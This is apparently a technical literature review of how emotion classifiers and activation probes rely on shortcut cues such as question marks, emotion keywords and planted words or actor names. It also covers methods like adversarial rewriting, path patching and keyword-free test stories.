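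*MERBench* (2024), a benchmark for recognising emotions from speech, video and text, comes closest to a punctuation audit. It groups question marks, exclamation marks and ellipses as "emotion-related punctuation" and measures how text classifiers perform without them. The classifiers were somewhat robust to the removal on most datasets. The exception was MELD, whose dialogue comes from the scripts of the television series *Friends*. MELD contains more of this punctuation, and many of its lines express emotion mainly through it. Because *MERBench* removes all three marks together, the result doesn't show what the question mark contributes.

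*Vietnamese Complaint Detection on E-Commerce Websites* (2021) removed all punctuation from customer reviews, in which question marks appear mostly in complaints. The paper calls the resulting drop in F1 significant, but it ranged from 0 to 1.4 points across six classifiers. The classifiers may still use questions as a cue, since words such as "why" remain without the question mark. In a related task, *Attending the Emotions to Detect Online Abusive Language* (2019) found that its best model often made mistakes on questions, particularly those without a question mark. Annotators had labelled several such questions neutral even though they contained profanity. This observation comes from reading through errors, and the paper doesn't count how often it happened.

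*Experiencers, Stimuli, or Targets* (2020) tested emotion words more directly by removing different parts of a text, such as the word that names the emotion or the phrase that describes its cause, and comparing the classifiers' answers. On one dataset, removing the cause improved the results. For example, the classifier labelled a headline about the tennis player Novak Djokovic being "happy to carry on cruising" as surprise, but correctly labelled it as joy once the cause was removed and "happy" remained. The paper suggests that the classifier overfit to descriptions of causes. At least for these texts, the explicit emotion word was more useful to the classifier than the situation.

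### Whether a cue belongs to the emotion

Even a complete audit would not show whether these cues are spurious. A sincere question fits the raters' definition of curiosity. *T-FIX* (2025), a benchmark for judging explanations written by language models, counts "genuine information-seeking phrases" such as "why is...?" as evidence of curiosity. It also lists "I don't get it", which contains a negation, as a clear sign of confusion. On this view, a probe that responds to questions has learned part of how curiosity appears in text, and a test set without questions would measure something narrower than curiosity.

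However, people also ask questions because they are angry or displeased, as the Vietnamese complaints show. The word "genuine" in the T-FIX criterion matters because a reader has to judge whether the writer wants an answer, which can't be determined from a question mark. People can also express curiosity without asking a question, as in a sentence beginning "I wonder how". A classifier that follows the word associations in GoEmotions could easily mislabel such a sentence as surprise, because "wonder" is one of the top five words for that emotion.

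Whether a cue is a shortcut probably depends on the cue. "Thank you" normally expresses gratitude, so apart from sarcasm ("thanks for nothing") it makes little sense to call the link between them a coincidence. Asking a question is good evidence of curiosity, but the question mark adds little. "How did they build that" is just as curious without it, so a probe whose prediction changes when the mark is removed relies on something readers don't need. The word "not" expresses no emotion by itself.

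Whether these cues count as shortcuts also depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. They are all legitimate if the claim is only that activations predict how GoEmotions raters label comments. A researcher who claims that a model represents curiosity or gratitude also needs to show that the probe recognises the emotion in other wordings.

### Rewriting comments until BERT fails

In *Hard Emotion Test Evaluation Sets for Language Models*, Sosea and Caragea (2025) had people rewrite texts from two datasets and tested classifiers on the new wordings. The datasets were GoEmotions and CancerEmo, a set of health forum posts labelled with eight emotions. They trained BERT on each dataset and kept the test texts it classified correctly, which were 1,745 of 3,067 from GoEmotions and 1,603 of 2,254 from CancerEmo.

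Five undergraduates with a background in linguistics and language processing then rewrote these texts. They had to preserve the meaning and the emotion but use fewer emotion words and more indirect expressions. After each attempt, the annotator saw whether BERT still predicted the right label and the model's confidence in that label. The annotator stopped as soon as BERT mislabeled the text, or after four attempts. The resulting test sets are GoEmotions.v2 and CancerEmo.v2.

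The annotator needed only one attempt to change BERT's prediction for "Easy money, thank you [NAME]". BERT originally gave gratitude a confidence of 0.99. When the annotator changed "thank you" to "shout out to you", the confidence fell to 0.21, below that of another label. So most of BERT's confidence depended on the word "thank", one of the strongest cues in the table above. This is a weakness, because a shout-out can express gratitude. But the rewrite also makes the gratitude less certain, since a shout-out could equally express admiration and "easy money" doesn't suggest gratitude.

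In a longer example, a man's wife has left him and he has relapsed after seven years clean. He writes that he is "just broken" and is "not seeing a point anymore". The first rewrite dropped both phrases, and BERT's confidence in sadness fell from 0.78 to 0.47. It was 0.42 and 0.48 for the next two rewrites. The fourth described the relapse as a return to "my old habits", and confidence fell to 0.23. The situation in this last version is still sad, but the writer no longer expresses any despair.

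Sosea and Caragea used EmoLex, a list of words that people associate with eight basic emotions, to describe how the texts changed. They call a text explicit if it contains a word associated with its own label, implicit if it has no emotion words, and misleading if its emotion words point to a different label. Their example of a misleading text is "amazing, I love when the rules change just before the deadline", which expresses anger. Of the texts that BERT originally classified correctly, 886 in GoEmotions (51%) and 954 in CancerEmo (60%) were explicit. After rewriting, there were 2.5 times as many implicit texts, twice as many misleading ones and far fewer explicit ones.

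Sosea and Caragea also report that the texts BERT classified correctly included twice as many explicit ones as the texts it got wrong. The two groups differ in size, so shares are a better comparison. In GoEmotions, 886 of the correctly classified texts (51%) were explicit, which implies 443 of the 1,322 errors (34%). In CancerEmo, 954 of the correctly classified texts (60%) were explicit, which would imply 477 of the 651 errors (73%). The higher share among the CancerEmo errors conflicts with the paper's statement that the errors were mostly implicit or misleading texts, so the evidence that explicit words made the original texts easy comes mainly from GoEmotions. Even there the count is rough, because EmoLex has no category for gratitude, curiosity or confusion.

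Sosea and Caragea examine negation in Appendix B, because annotators can often replace an emotion word with its negated opposite, as in changing "I feel good" to "I don't feel bad at all". Few of the texts that BERT had classified correctly contained a negation. The share rose with the first rewrite and levelled off by the third and fourth. Sosea and Caragea plot these rates without stating exact values, and suggest that the harder texts needed subtler changes than a negation. They didn't test whether BERT associates "not" with a particular emotion. A classifier that fails on "I don't feel bad at all" may well have ignored the negation and responded to "bad".

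### How much of the fall is built in

BERT's macro F1 fell from 0.59 on the original GoEmotions texts to 0.05 on the final version of GoEmotions.v2. ChatGPT, with up to ten solved examples in its prompt, fell from 0.61 to 0.18. On CancerEmo.v2, BERT fell from 0.73 to 0.09 and ChatGPT from 0.75 to 0.17.

BERT's score falls almost entirely because of how Sosea and Caragea built the test. The final set contains 1,322 unchanged comments that BERT had misclassified from the start and 1,745 that annotators rewrote. The annotators got BERT to misclassify 523 of the rewritten comments after one attempt, 705 after two and 276 after three. They made a fourth attempt on the other 241 and failed on 93. BERT should therefore be right on 93 of 3,067 comments, or 3%. Its expected score at each earlier stage follows from the same counts.

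| GoEmotions test set | BERT's accuracy implied by the counts | BERT's F1 | ChatGPT's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 57% | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| After one round | 40% | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| After two rounds | 17% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| After three rounds | 8% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| After four rounds | 3% | 0.05 | 0.18 |

BERT's F1 stays slightly above the implied accuracy, partly because F1 is a different measure and partly because Sosea and Caragea averaged it over five training runs. The table still shows that readers can learn very little about BERT from the score of 0.05, because a process that continues until a classifier fails will give it a score near zero, whatever the reason for its mistakes.

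ChatGPT's drop is more informative, because the annotators never saw its answers. The 1,322 comments that nobody rewrote are the same in the original and final sets, so the whole 43-point drop comes from the other 57% of the comments. If F1 behaved like accuracy, ChatGPT's score on those comments would have dropped by about 76 points, from at least 76% to at most 24%.

Rewording alone doesn't seem to explain this. For comparison, Sosea and Caragea had a translation model turn the texts into German and back, using a setting that produced unusually varied wording. BERT's F1 fell only to 0.55 and ChatGPT's to 0.59. This is a milder test, though, because the automatic rewrites kept many of the emotion words and stayed closer to the original wording than the annotators' later attempts did.

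The larger doubt is whether the rewritten texts still express the original emotion. If an annotator accidentally removed the gratitude from a comment, BERT would stop predicting "gratitude", and the rewrite would count as a success. The procedure therefore tends to stop at rewrites that have lost their emotion, and any classifier would be marked wrong on them. RoBERTa, which was not used in the rewriting, fell from 0.58 to 0.06, almost as far as BERT. It may have learned the same cues from the same training data, but a similar drop would occur if many of the labels no longer fitted the texts.

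To check for this, Sosea and Caragea gave 175 texts from each dataset to outside annotators, who judged whether the original and the rewrite had a similar meaning and conveyed the same emotion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The students had also gone through three rounds of training, and experts accepted 96% of their rewrites in the last round. The rewrites are therefore unlikely to have lost the emotion on a large scale.

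But an alpha of 0.75 measures agreement between annotators, not the share of rewrites that kept their emotion. A reader who sees "thank you" in the original will find gratitude in "shout out to you" more readily than someone who sees only the rewrite. And if the 175 GoEmotions texts were a random sample, only about 24 would have come from the group that needed a fourth attempt, where the meaning had the most chance to drift. A stricter check would have new raters label the rewritten comments without seeing the originals, and compare their agreement with that on the original comments. Without this check, ChatGPT's results support the claim that explicit wording matters a great deal, but they don't show how much of the drop is due to the model.

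Training on rewritten texts helped only a little. Sosea and Caragea rewrote 500 training texts from each dataset and trained BERT to give consistent answers across the versions of each text. This raised BERT's F1 on the final GoEmotions set from 0.05 to 0.08. The best score on that set was 0.19, from OPT-IML, an open model with rewritten examples in its prompt.

All of these models are old, and they answered directly, without a probe. There seem to be no results for newer models on either of the rewritten sets. *Quantifying the Affective Gap* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026) tests Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on a different task with 13 emotions. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) covers GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the original GoEmotions comments.

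Scores on the original comments can't replace the missing results either. In *Identifying Effective Strategies in Prompt Evolution for Stress and Emotion Prediction*, Yi, Yi and colleagues (2026) reached a macro F1 of only 0.25 with Qwen3-32B, even after an automatic search for better prompts. That is far below ChatGPT's 0.61, but the two tests differ. Yi and colleagues used 200 comments and allowed several labels for each, while Sosea and Caragea started from 3,067 comments, fewer than the 5,427 in the official *GoEmotions* test set.

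## Experiments that plant a cue in the training data

When annotators reword a comment until a classifier fails, they may change the emotion as well as the wording. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue themselves. They choose a word unrelated to the labels, such as "honestly", insert it more often in some classes than in others, and train a classifier on the result. Then they test the classifier on texts where the word appears in the classes where it was less common in training. Moving the word doesn't change the correct labels, so if accuracy falls when nothing else has changed, the word caused the fall.

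Planting a cue also lets researchers control how well it predicts the label. They can vary its frequency (the share of training texts that contain it) and its purity (the share of those texts that have the label it predicts). Niven and Kao's coverage and productivity measure much the same things in existing data. In real Reddit comments, question marks usually come with question words and a certain word order, so researchers can't vary their frequency without changing those too.

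### Seven kinds of planted cue

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted seven kinds of cue in GoEmotions comments, Yelp reviews and beer reviews. They sorted the cues into three classes based on the occurrence of certain words, the style of the text, and the concepts it discusses. The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on texts with each cue at full strength. The anti-shortcut test set reverses the link between cue and label. The results for the two concept cues come from the beer reviews, where the model predicts the rating of the beer's palate (how it feels in the mouth), and the other results come from GoEmotions.

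| Kind of cue | What goes with the label | Normal test | Anti-shortcut test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single term | The word "honestly" | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| Synonym | Any of 15 phrases such as "to be honest" | 91.0% | 50.2% |
| Category | A sentence naming a country instead of a city | 91.5% | 33.7% |
| Register | Formal instead of casual wording | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| Author | The style of Shakespeare instead of Hemingway | 73.7% | 18.7% |
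| Concept occurrence | A passage on the beer's aroma instead of its appearance | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| Concept correlation | An opinion of the aroma that matches the palate rating | 91.2% | 69.5% |

Zhou and colleagues kept only four GoEmotions labels, which they treat as a scale of rising intensity: neutral, amusement, joy and excitement. This left 1,619 training comments and 680 test comments. They deleted every "honestly" and then inserted the word with a probability of 0% for neutral, 33.3% for amusement, 66.7% for joy and 100% for excitement. In the anti-shortcut test set, every neutral comment contains the word and no excited comment does.

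A strength parameter λ, between 0 and 1, multiplies these probabilities in the training data. At λ = 0.6, for example, "honestly" appears in 60% of the excited comments, 40% of the joyful ones and 20% of the amused ones. Both test sets always have the cue at full strength.

| Strength in training | Normal test | Unmodified comments | Anti-shortcut test |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.0 | 91.4% | 88.8% | 20.3% |
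| λ = 0.8 | 80.2% | 85.1% | 49.3% |
| λ = 0.6 | 86.5% | 88.5% | 81.0% |

With the cue at full strength, BERT scored below 25% on the anti-shortcut set, which is chance accuracy for four labels. Yet the planted word raised its accuracy on the normal test by less than three points compared with the unmodified comments. So a cue can inflate a score very little and still determine most of the answers when it conflicts with the emotion. BERT must also have learned a good deal about the emotions, or it would have done badly without the word.

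The unmodified comments are an imperfect baseline because none of them contains "honestly", and in training, comments without that word were more likely to be neutral. If neutral comments are the largest group, a bias towards "neutral" would keep accuracy high even if BERT missed many of the others. Macro F1, which counts the four labels equally, shows a wider gap than accuracy, falling from 0.83 on the normal test to 0.71 on the unmodified comments.

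BERT's reliance on "honestly" fell much faster than the cue's strength. At λ = 0.6, the word still never appeared in a neutral training comment, but the gap between the normal and anti-shortcut tests was only 5.5 points. BERT probably had to use emotion words to classify the many comments without the cue, and could then use them on the rest. A natural cue that appears in only part of a class may therefore do less harm than the planted cue did at full strength.

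A search for suspicious words would miss the category cue. Zhou and colleagues used different countries and cities in the training and test sets, so BERT could not have memorised the names. It had instead learned to tell countries from cities, and its accuracy fell by 58 points when the researchers swapped the two.

Models designed to resist shortcuts also had trouble. A2R selects the sentences that best support a label and classifies only those. When the cue was the word "honestly", its macro F1 was 0.530 on the normal test and 0.380 on the anti-shortcut test. BERT's score fell much further, from 0.834 to 0.353, but its normal score was far higher. The category cue barely changed A2R's score (0.461 against 0.450), perhaps because the country or city was in a separate sentence that the model could leave out. It could not leave out formal wording in the same way, and its score fell from 0.509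 to 0.220.

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. With the word "honestly" as the cue, macro F1 fell from 0.761 to 0.442 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.714 to 0.485 for Llama 3 8B. The fall for Llama 2 13B, from 0.675 to 0.565, was not statistically significant. All three models lost less than 0.02 when the cues were countries and cities, but more than 0.3 when they were the styles of Shakespeare and Hemingway. Larger or newer models were not consistently more robust, although even Llama 3 is now an old model.

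### Actor names in film reviews

Even an uncommon cue can have a large effect. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify two-sentence extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced the actors' names in some training reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews (the "good" actor) and another's only in negative ones (the "bad" actor). The labels were arbitrary, and in one run the good actor was Morgan Freeman and the bad one was Adam Sandler.

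The planted names appeared in 0.3% of the training data, or about 72 reviews. Eshuijs and colleagues then tested each review with its original actor, with the good actor and with the bad one. The results are averages over four models, each trained with a different pair of names.

| Accuracy | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

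Naming the good actor in a negative review cut accuracy from about 70% to 33%. The drop depended heavily on the name, with accuracy at 56% for Morgan Freeman and 16% for Meryl Streep.

An ordinary held-out test would almost certainly miss this shortcut. So few reviews contain a planted name that a cue-only baseline, which uses the names and guesses on all other reviews, would beat guessing by less than one percentage point. That small gain would make the shortcut look harmless, even though the model misclassifies about two thirds of the negative reviews that name the good actor.

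Eshuijs and colleagues also varied the frequency and purity of the names. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, accuracy on negative reviews with the good actor fell to between 1% and 7%. At 0.1%, or about 24 reviews, the effect was about 15 points for two of the four actors and at most one point for the other two. The model still picked up the names at this frequency when purity was 80%, meaning that a name appeared about 19 times with one label and five times with the other. Accuracy then fell by an average of 4 points when the name pointed to the wrong label.

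### Finding the attention heads that use the name

Eshuijs and colleagues investigated which components of GPT-2 carried the influence of the actor's name to the last position, where the model predicts one of the two labels. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

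They took 200 positive reviews that named the bad actor and made a copy of each, replacing his name with a random one of the same length and gender. They ran both versions through the model and stored the activations. Then they used a method called path patching, in which they ran the originals again but replaced one component's output with its output from the copy. If the replacement greatly reduces the model's preference for "negative", the component must have carried some of the actor's influence.

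The largest effect came from one attention head in the last layer, with smaller effects from two heads in the layer before it. Eshuijs and colleagues call these Label Heads. The main head attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output moved the answer further towards one label. A second round of patching traced the information mainly to the feed-forward network in the first layer, which probably retrieves what the model has learned about the actor.

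GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the vector at the name's position can't contain information from later words. The Label Heads copy evidence for a label from that position. If a review begins excitedly, names Morgan Freeman and ends with the viewer falling asleep, the vector at his name already contains evidence for "positive" before the model reaches the ending. Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision. "Premature" refers to the position in the text. The Label Heads are in the network's final layers, and the model can still use later words when it answers.

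These components explain more than half of the effect. Replacing a random name with the bad actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 points. Keeping the random name and copying in only these components' activations from the review with the bad actor's name lowered accuracy by 11 points.

Eshuijs and colleagues turned the finding into a detection method, Head-based Token Attribution. It gives every token *i* in a text the score

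score(*i*) = Σ over selected heads of [attention to *i*] × [label evidence at *i*]

The label evidence is how far the head's output would move the model towards one label if the head copied only from position *i*. A high score on a token that readers would consider irrelevant suggests a shortcut. The method separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME, an older method that removes words and records how the prediction changes. It also produced a wider gap between their scores and needed only one run of the model. In a review without a planted name, it gave its highest score to the "10" in the rating "4/10".

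Switching off the selected heads raised accuracy on negative reviews with the good actor from 31.6% to 61.8%, while results with the original actors changed by less than one point. This is strong evidence that these heads are responsible for much of the shortcut. However, the heads are harder to find when the cue is rare. In models trained on fewer planted names, more components contributed to the effect, and the most important head eventually responded the same way to planted and random names.

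The method could also be misleading about punctuation. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a model may store the meaning of a sentence at the final full stop, which would then get a high score. The same could happen with a question mark, so a high score there might mean either that the classifier relies on the mark itself or that it uses the meaning of the whole question, stored at that position.

### From trained models to probes

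In these experiments, training could change the language model's weights. A probe uses only the model's existing activations, so a planted cue can affect it only if those activations contain the cue. AFR, one of the models Zhou and colleagues tested, is fairly similar to a probe. It first fine-tunes BERT, then retrains only the last layer, giving more weight to examples that go against the correlation. With "honestly" as the planted word in GoEmotions, its accuracy still fell from 90.2% to 20.8%. But fine-tuning had already adapted BERT's activations to the planted word, so a probe on an unmodified model might do better.

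Kumar and colleagues tested probes more directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to decide whether a MultiNLI hypothesis contradicts its premise, then trained a probe on its activations to detect "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The probe is supposed to detect these words, but it might detect contradiction instead when the two are correlated. They built several versions of the dataset with different values of κ, the share of texts in which the word and contradiction labels agree. The labels are unrelated at κ = 0.5 and always agree at κ = 1.

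The researchers used a contradiction classifier whose training texts either all contained a negation word or all lacked one, so negation did not help it detect contradiction. They repeatedly trained a probe for negation and deleted its direction from the activations. If the probes had found only negation, the classifier would have kept its accuracy, but its accuracy fell to chance at every value of κ they tried except 0.5. The probes had therefore also picked up features of contradiction, and deleting their directions removed those features too.

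The same correlation can make a probe seem to detect a feature that the activations don't encode. If κ is 0.8, a probe that reads only contradiction will score 80% at detecting negation words, even if the activations contain no information about them.

Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score to measure how much a classifier relies on such a correlation. It uses only the texts where the cue points to the wrong label:

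ψ = |1 − A₀ / A₀*|

Here A₀ is the classifier's accuracy on those texts, and A₀* is the accuracy of a second classifier whose training texts all have the same value of the cue, for example no question marks. If a curiosity probe got 60% of these texts right and the second probe got 90%, ψ would be about 0.33. If both got 60%, ψ would be zero, because the texts themselves are hard. The "Hard" SNLI pairs lacked this comparison. On artificial data where Kumar and colleagues could change the cue itself, the correlation between ψ and the resulting change in the classifier's predictions was 0.83.

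### Which of two features a probe follows

When a cue and the target concept always appear together in training, a probe has no way of telling which one the label stands for. A little algebra suggests which it will follow. Suppose, as before, that curiosity adds a vector *u* to a text's activation and a question mark adds *v*. If every curious training text has a question mark and no other text does, a probe that uses the difference between the class averages has the direction *w* = *u* + *v*. A curious text without a question mark and an incurious text with one differ by *u* − *v*, so the difference between their scores is

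(*u* + *v*)·(*u* − *v*) = |*u*|² − |*v*|²

If this is positive, the probe gives the curious text the higher score, and if it is negative, the text with the question mark scores higher. The squared length of each vector therefore acts as the strength of its feature. Researchers can measure this strength without training a probe by comparing the average activations of texts with and without the feature, while keeping the other feature balanced between the two groups.

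For example, if *u* has length 2 and *v* has length 3, the difference is 4 − 9 = −5, so the question mark far outweighs the concept. The concept has relatively more influence when the correlation is weaker. With the question-mark rates from the first section, the probe's direction is *u* + 0.5*v*. If *u* and *v* are perpendicular, the difference becomes |*u*|² − 0.5|*v*|² = −0.5, so the two features nearly balance. This is only a rough guide, because logistic regression also takes the spread of the activations into account.

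The calculation implies that it matters which tokens the probe reads. If the probe reads an average over all tokens, a single question mark at the end of a long text should have a small effect, because it changes few of the vectors. If the probe reads only the last token, that token may be the question mark itself, which would probably make *v* much longer. The wording of a question affects many tokens, so it could remain a strong cue in both cases.

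### Comparing a label probe with a cue probe

Another check is to train one probe on the label and a second on the cue, then compare their directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*w*_label, *w*_cue) = *w*_label · *w*_cue / (|*w*_label| |*w*_cue|)

A cosine of 1 means the two probes have the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so even 0.2 would be far above chance.

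A high cosine between two probes trained on the same data is easy to misread, because each probe can include part of the other's feature. In the invented dataset from the first section, 78% of the texts with a question mark are curious, against 27% of those without. A probe for question marks therefore has the direction *v* + 0.51*u*, while the curiosity probe has *u* + 0.5*v*. If *u* and *v* are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the probes is 0.80, even though the model represents curiosity and question marks separately.

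Training the cue probe on texts where question marks are equally common in both classes gives it the direction *v*. Its cosine with the curiosity probe is then 0.45, which comes only from the curiosity probe's use of question marks. The cosine measures the angle between the two probes' weights, not how much a question mark changes the curiosity score. Researchers can measure that change by adding or removing a question mark in the same text.

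### Planted cues are cleaner than natural ones

"Honestly" is easy to plant because it has little to do with the rest of the comment. A natural question mark, however, belongs to a question that may express real curiosity. Removing only the mark leaves other signs of the question, and removing the whole question may also remove the emotion. The large drops with planted words therefore show that classifiers can learn such cues, but not how much question marks inflate an emotion probe's score.

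A planted cue may also be unrealistically strong, since few words in natural data appear in every text of one class and in none of another. The actor names more closely resemble some real cues. In SNLI, for example, "nobody" is about as rare as the names and nearly as exclusive to one class. The results for actors make it plausible that such a word could largely determine a model's answer wherever it appears. But "nobody" often helps to express the contradiction, whereas an actor's name does not express the reviewer's opinion of the film.

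Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for planting overly simple cues, such as single letters or punctuation marks. Their style cues are more realistic, but they had to use Llama 2 70B to rewrite the texts, which could have changed the emotion. GPT-4 gave the rewritten GoEmotions comments 4.0 to 4.2 out of 5 for preserving the original attitude, where 4 means "75% similar". Making the cues more realistic therefore weakened the main advantage of planting them, which is that the experimenter knows the right answer.

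Researchers can avoid the rewriting problem by selecting texts instead of altering them. In their MultiNLI experiment, Kumar and colleagues used naturally occurring negation words and set only their correlation with the label. Researchers could do the same with GoEmotions by choosing curious and other comments so that question marks are strongly correlated with curiosity in one training set and uncorrelated with it in another. They could then test a probe trained on each set on the same balanced comments. Any difference in accuracy would show the effect of that correlation, including the effect of any question words that appear with the marks.

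## Emotion probes on stories without emotion words

Texts in which emotion words occur independently of the emotion are hard to find, because people who write about their anger often name it. Researchers can instead write stories that convey an emotion through the situation alone, and in 2026 a clinical psychologist published two sets of them. In tests on six language models, probes could still tell the emotional stories from neutral ones almost perfectly, but they were somewhat worse at telling eight emotions apart.

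### Probes that work across datasets

Earlier studies found that emotion probes work in many layers and on many datasets. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025), one of these studies, used linear probes and located emotion processing mainly in the middle layers, according to the summary in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026).

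Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, used neutral sentences and versions of them rewritten to express different emotions. They derived a 50-dimensional space from the models' activations on these sentences, then tested it on eight human-written datasets in English and five other languages. The average activation for each emotion pointed in much the same direction in the human and synthetic texts, with cosines of 0.83 to 0.94. Probe accuracy was much weaker, at 39% to 47% depending on the model and language group, though the paper describes it as "above-chance" in one place and "high" in another.

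Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, swapped emotion vectors between datasets. An emotion vector is a direction in the activations associated with one emotion. Their test takes two texts, only one of which expresses the emotion, and checks whether that text's activation extends further along the vector, so guessing gives 50%. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors derived from texts written by a language model were right for 93% of the pairs from crowd-enVENT, in which crowd workers describe events that made them feel an emotion. Vectors derived from crowd-enVENT itself also scored 93%. On tweets, the borrowed vectors scored 79% and the tweets' own vectors 75%. (These are averages over the emotions, using the best layer for each.)

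These results could come from a cue that the datasets share, as could the classifier's transfer from SNLI's hypotheses to GPT-4's. Emotion words are an obvious candidate. For example, a probe that detects only words such as "furious" scores 80% on a balanced dataset where they appear in 70% of the angry texts and 10% of the others. It still scores 75% on a second balanced dataset where the rates are 60% and 10%. Testing in another language may not help either, because a multilingual model could represent "furious" and its translations similarly.

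Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objects that the texts in both Tak's and Reichman's studies contain explicit emotion words. According to *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), it is still unclear how emotion representations change with the source of the material.

### Ninety-six stories and 96 neutral texts

Keeman wrote 96 short stories, 12 for each of eight emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. They contain no emotion words and no descriptions of what a character feels. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, and a man's photograph and a small urn across from the woman's seat. The stories for each emotion cover three topics. Those for grief, for example, are about a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship.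 Another 96 texts cover the same topics without the emotion. For comparison, Keeman took 80 texts with emotion words from crowd-enVENT, ten per emotion.

The models were Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Each prompt gave two solved examples, then the text, and ended with "Answer:". The probe read the activation at that final colon, not at the text's own final punctuation mark.

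Asking the model for an emotion can greatly raise a probe's accuracy. When Maheswaran and Desarkar probed Llama 3.1 8B on tweets, accuracy peaked at 57% without an instruction and 81% with one. A probe at the end of such a prompt may partly detect the answer the model is about to give.

Probes that separated Keeman's emotional stories from the neutral texts reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 in all six models, within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. The solved examples contained emotion words, but leaving them out did not lower the score in the one model where Keeman tried it. Keeman calls the ability to separate emotional from neutral texts "affect reception" and the ability to tell emotions apart "emotion categorization". The table shows how well the probes categorized emotions, depending on the texts they were trained and tested on.

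| AUROC for eight emotions | Keywords in both | Keywords in neither | Trained with, tested without | Trained without, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
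| Gemma 2 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

The main result is that scores drop by 1% to 7% from the first column to the second, with the largest drops in the smallest models. The scores are AUROCs, not accuracies. An AUROC for eight classes is normally an average over several two-way comparisons, so guessing gives 0.5 rather than the 12.5% that Keeman uses as a baseline.

Keeman trained new probes for the keyword-free stories, so the 1% to 7% drop shows how much harder the emotions are to identify without keywords, not how far an ordinary emotion probe relies on them. The third column is more relevant to that reliance, because it covers probes trained on texts with keywords, which lost between 6 and 19 points on stories without them. Some of that loss probably has other causes, since crowd workers wrote one set of texts and a psychologist wrote the other.

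The third column is also the best evidence that ordinary emotion probes detect more than emotion words. A probe that responded only to words such as "furious" would score about 0.5 on stories that contain no such words, but the lowest score was 0.809.

Transfer in the opposite direction worked better in every model. Keeman concludes that keyword-free stories give a purer emotion signal. A simpler explanation is that the texts with keywords are easier to classify, as the first column suggests. For Gemma 2 9B base, training the probe on the other kind of text instead of the same kind lowers its score by 4.6 points on the keyword-free stories and 4.2 points on the keyword-rich texts. In all four larger models, the two losses differ by about two points or less.

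In another test, keywords mattered more to the small models. Switching off the attention heads in one layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B reduced its accuracy by 52.5% on texts with keywords and by 91.7% on the stories. No single layer was as important in the larger models. Keeman suggests that keywords let a small model skip work that it otherwise has to spread over many layers.

Keeman used three topics per emotion to check whether the models encode an emotion, such as grief, rather than a topic, such as bereavement. The check compared the similarity of stories about the same emotion on different topics with the similarity of stories about different emotions. The results were inconclusive because none of the 48 tests, one per emotion per model, was significant after correction for multiple testing, and Keeman estimates that the tests had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting effects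 of the observed size.

### Vivid stories with no emotion

A near-perfect score may mean that the two groups of texts differ in some simple way. Keeman's emotional stories were more vivid than the neutral texts, so a probe could have detected vividness rather than emotion. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 neutral stories about subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and a morning market, similar to the emotional stories in length, sentence structure and amount of sensory detail.

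The probe for emotional stories gave these texts an average probability of 0.04 and classified none of them as emotional. A description of a salt flat scored highest, at 0.34. The emotional stories averaged 0.999.

The contrast between 0.04 and 0.999 is somewhat exaggerated, because the probe was trained on the emotional stories but not on the 24 vivid neutral ones. Keeman also ran this test on only one model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B. Still, because the vivid stories were not in the training data, their low scores make vividness an unlikely explanation for the probe's results on that model.

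The vivid stories don't rule out the possibility that a probe detects conflict or danger rather than emotion. Keeman deliberately kept human stakes, relationships, moral questions, urgency and physical danger out of these stories, so a probe that detected any of those features would also give them low scores.

### What activation patching transferred

Keeman also used activation patching, a simpler method related to the path patching that Eshuijs and colleagues used to trace actors' names. In the main experiment, Keeman took the model's activation at the final colon of a text with keywords, copied it into the model's run on a keyword-free story, and recorded how the model's answer changed.

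The patch succeeded in all 17 pairs of texts with different emotions and in 75% to 87.5% of the eight pairs with the same emotion. Keeman concludes that the patch carries a general signal that the text is emotional, rather than a particular emotion, and that this signal helps the model name the target story's own emotion.

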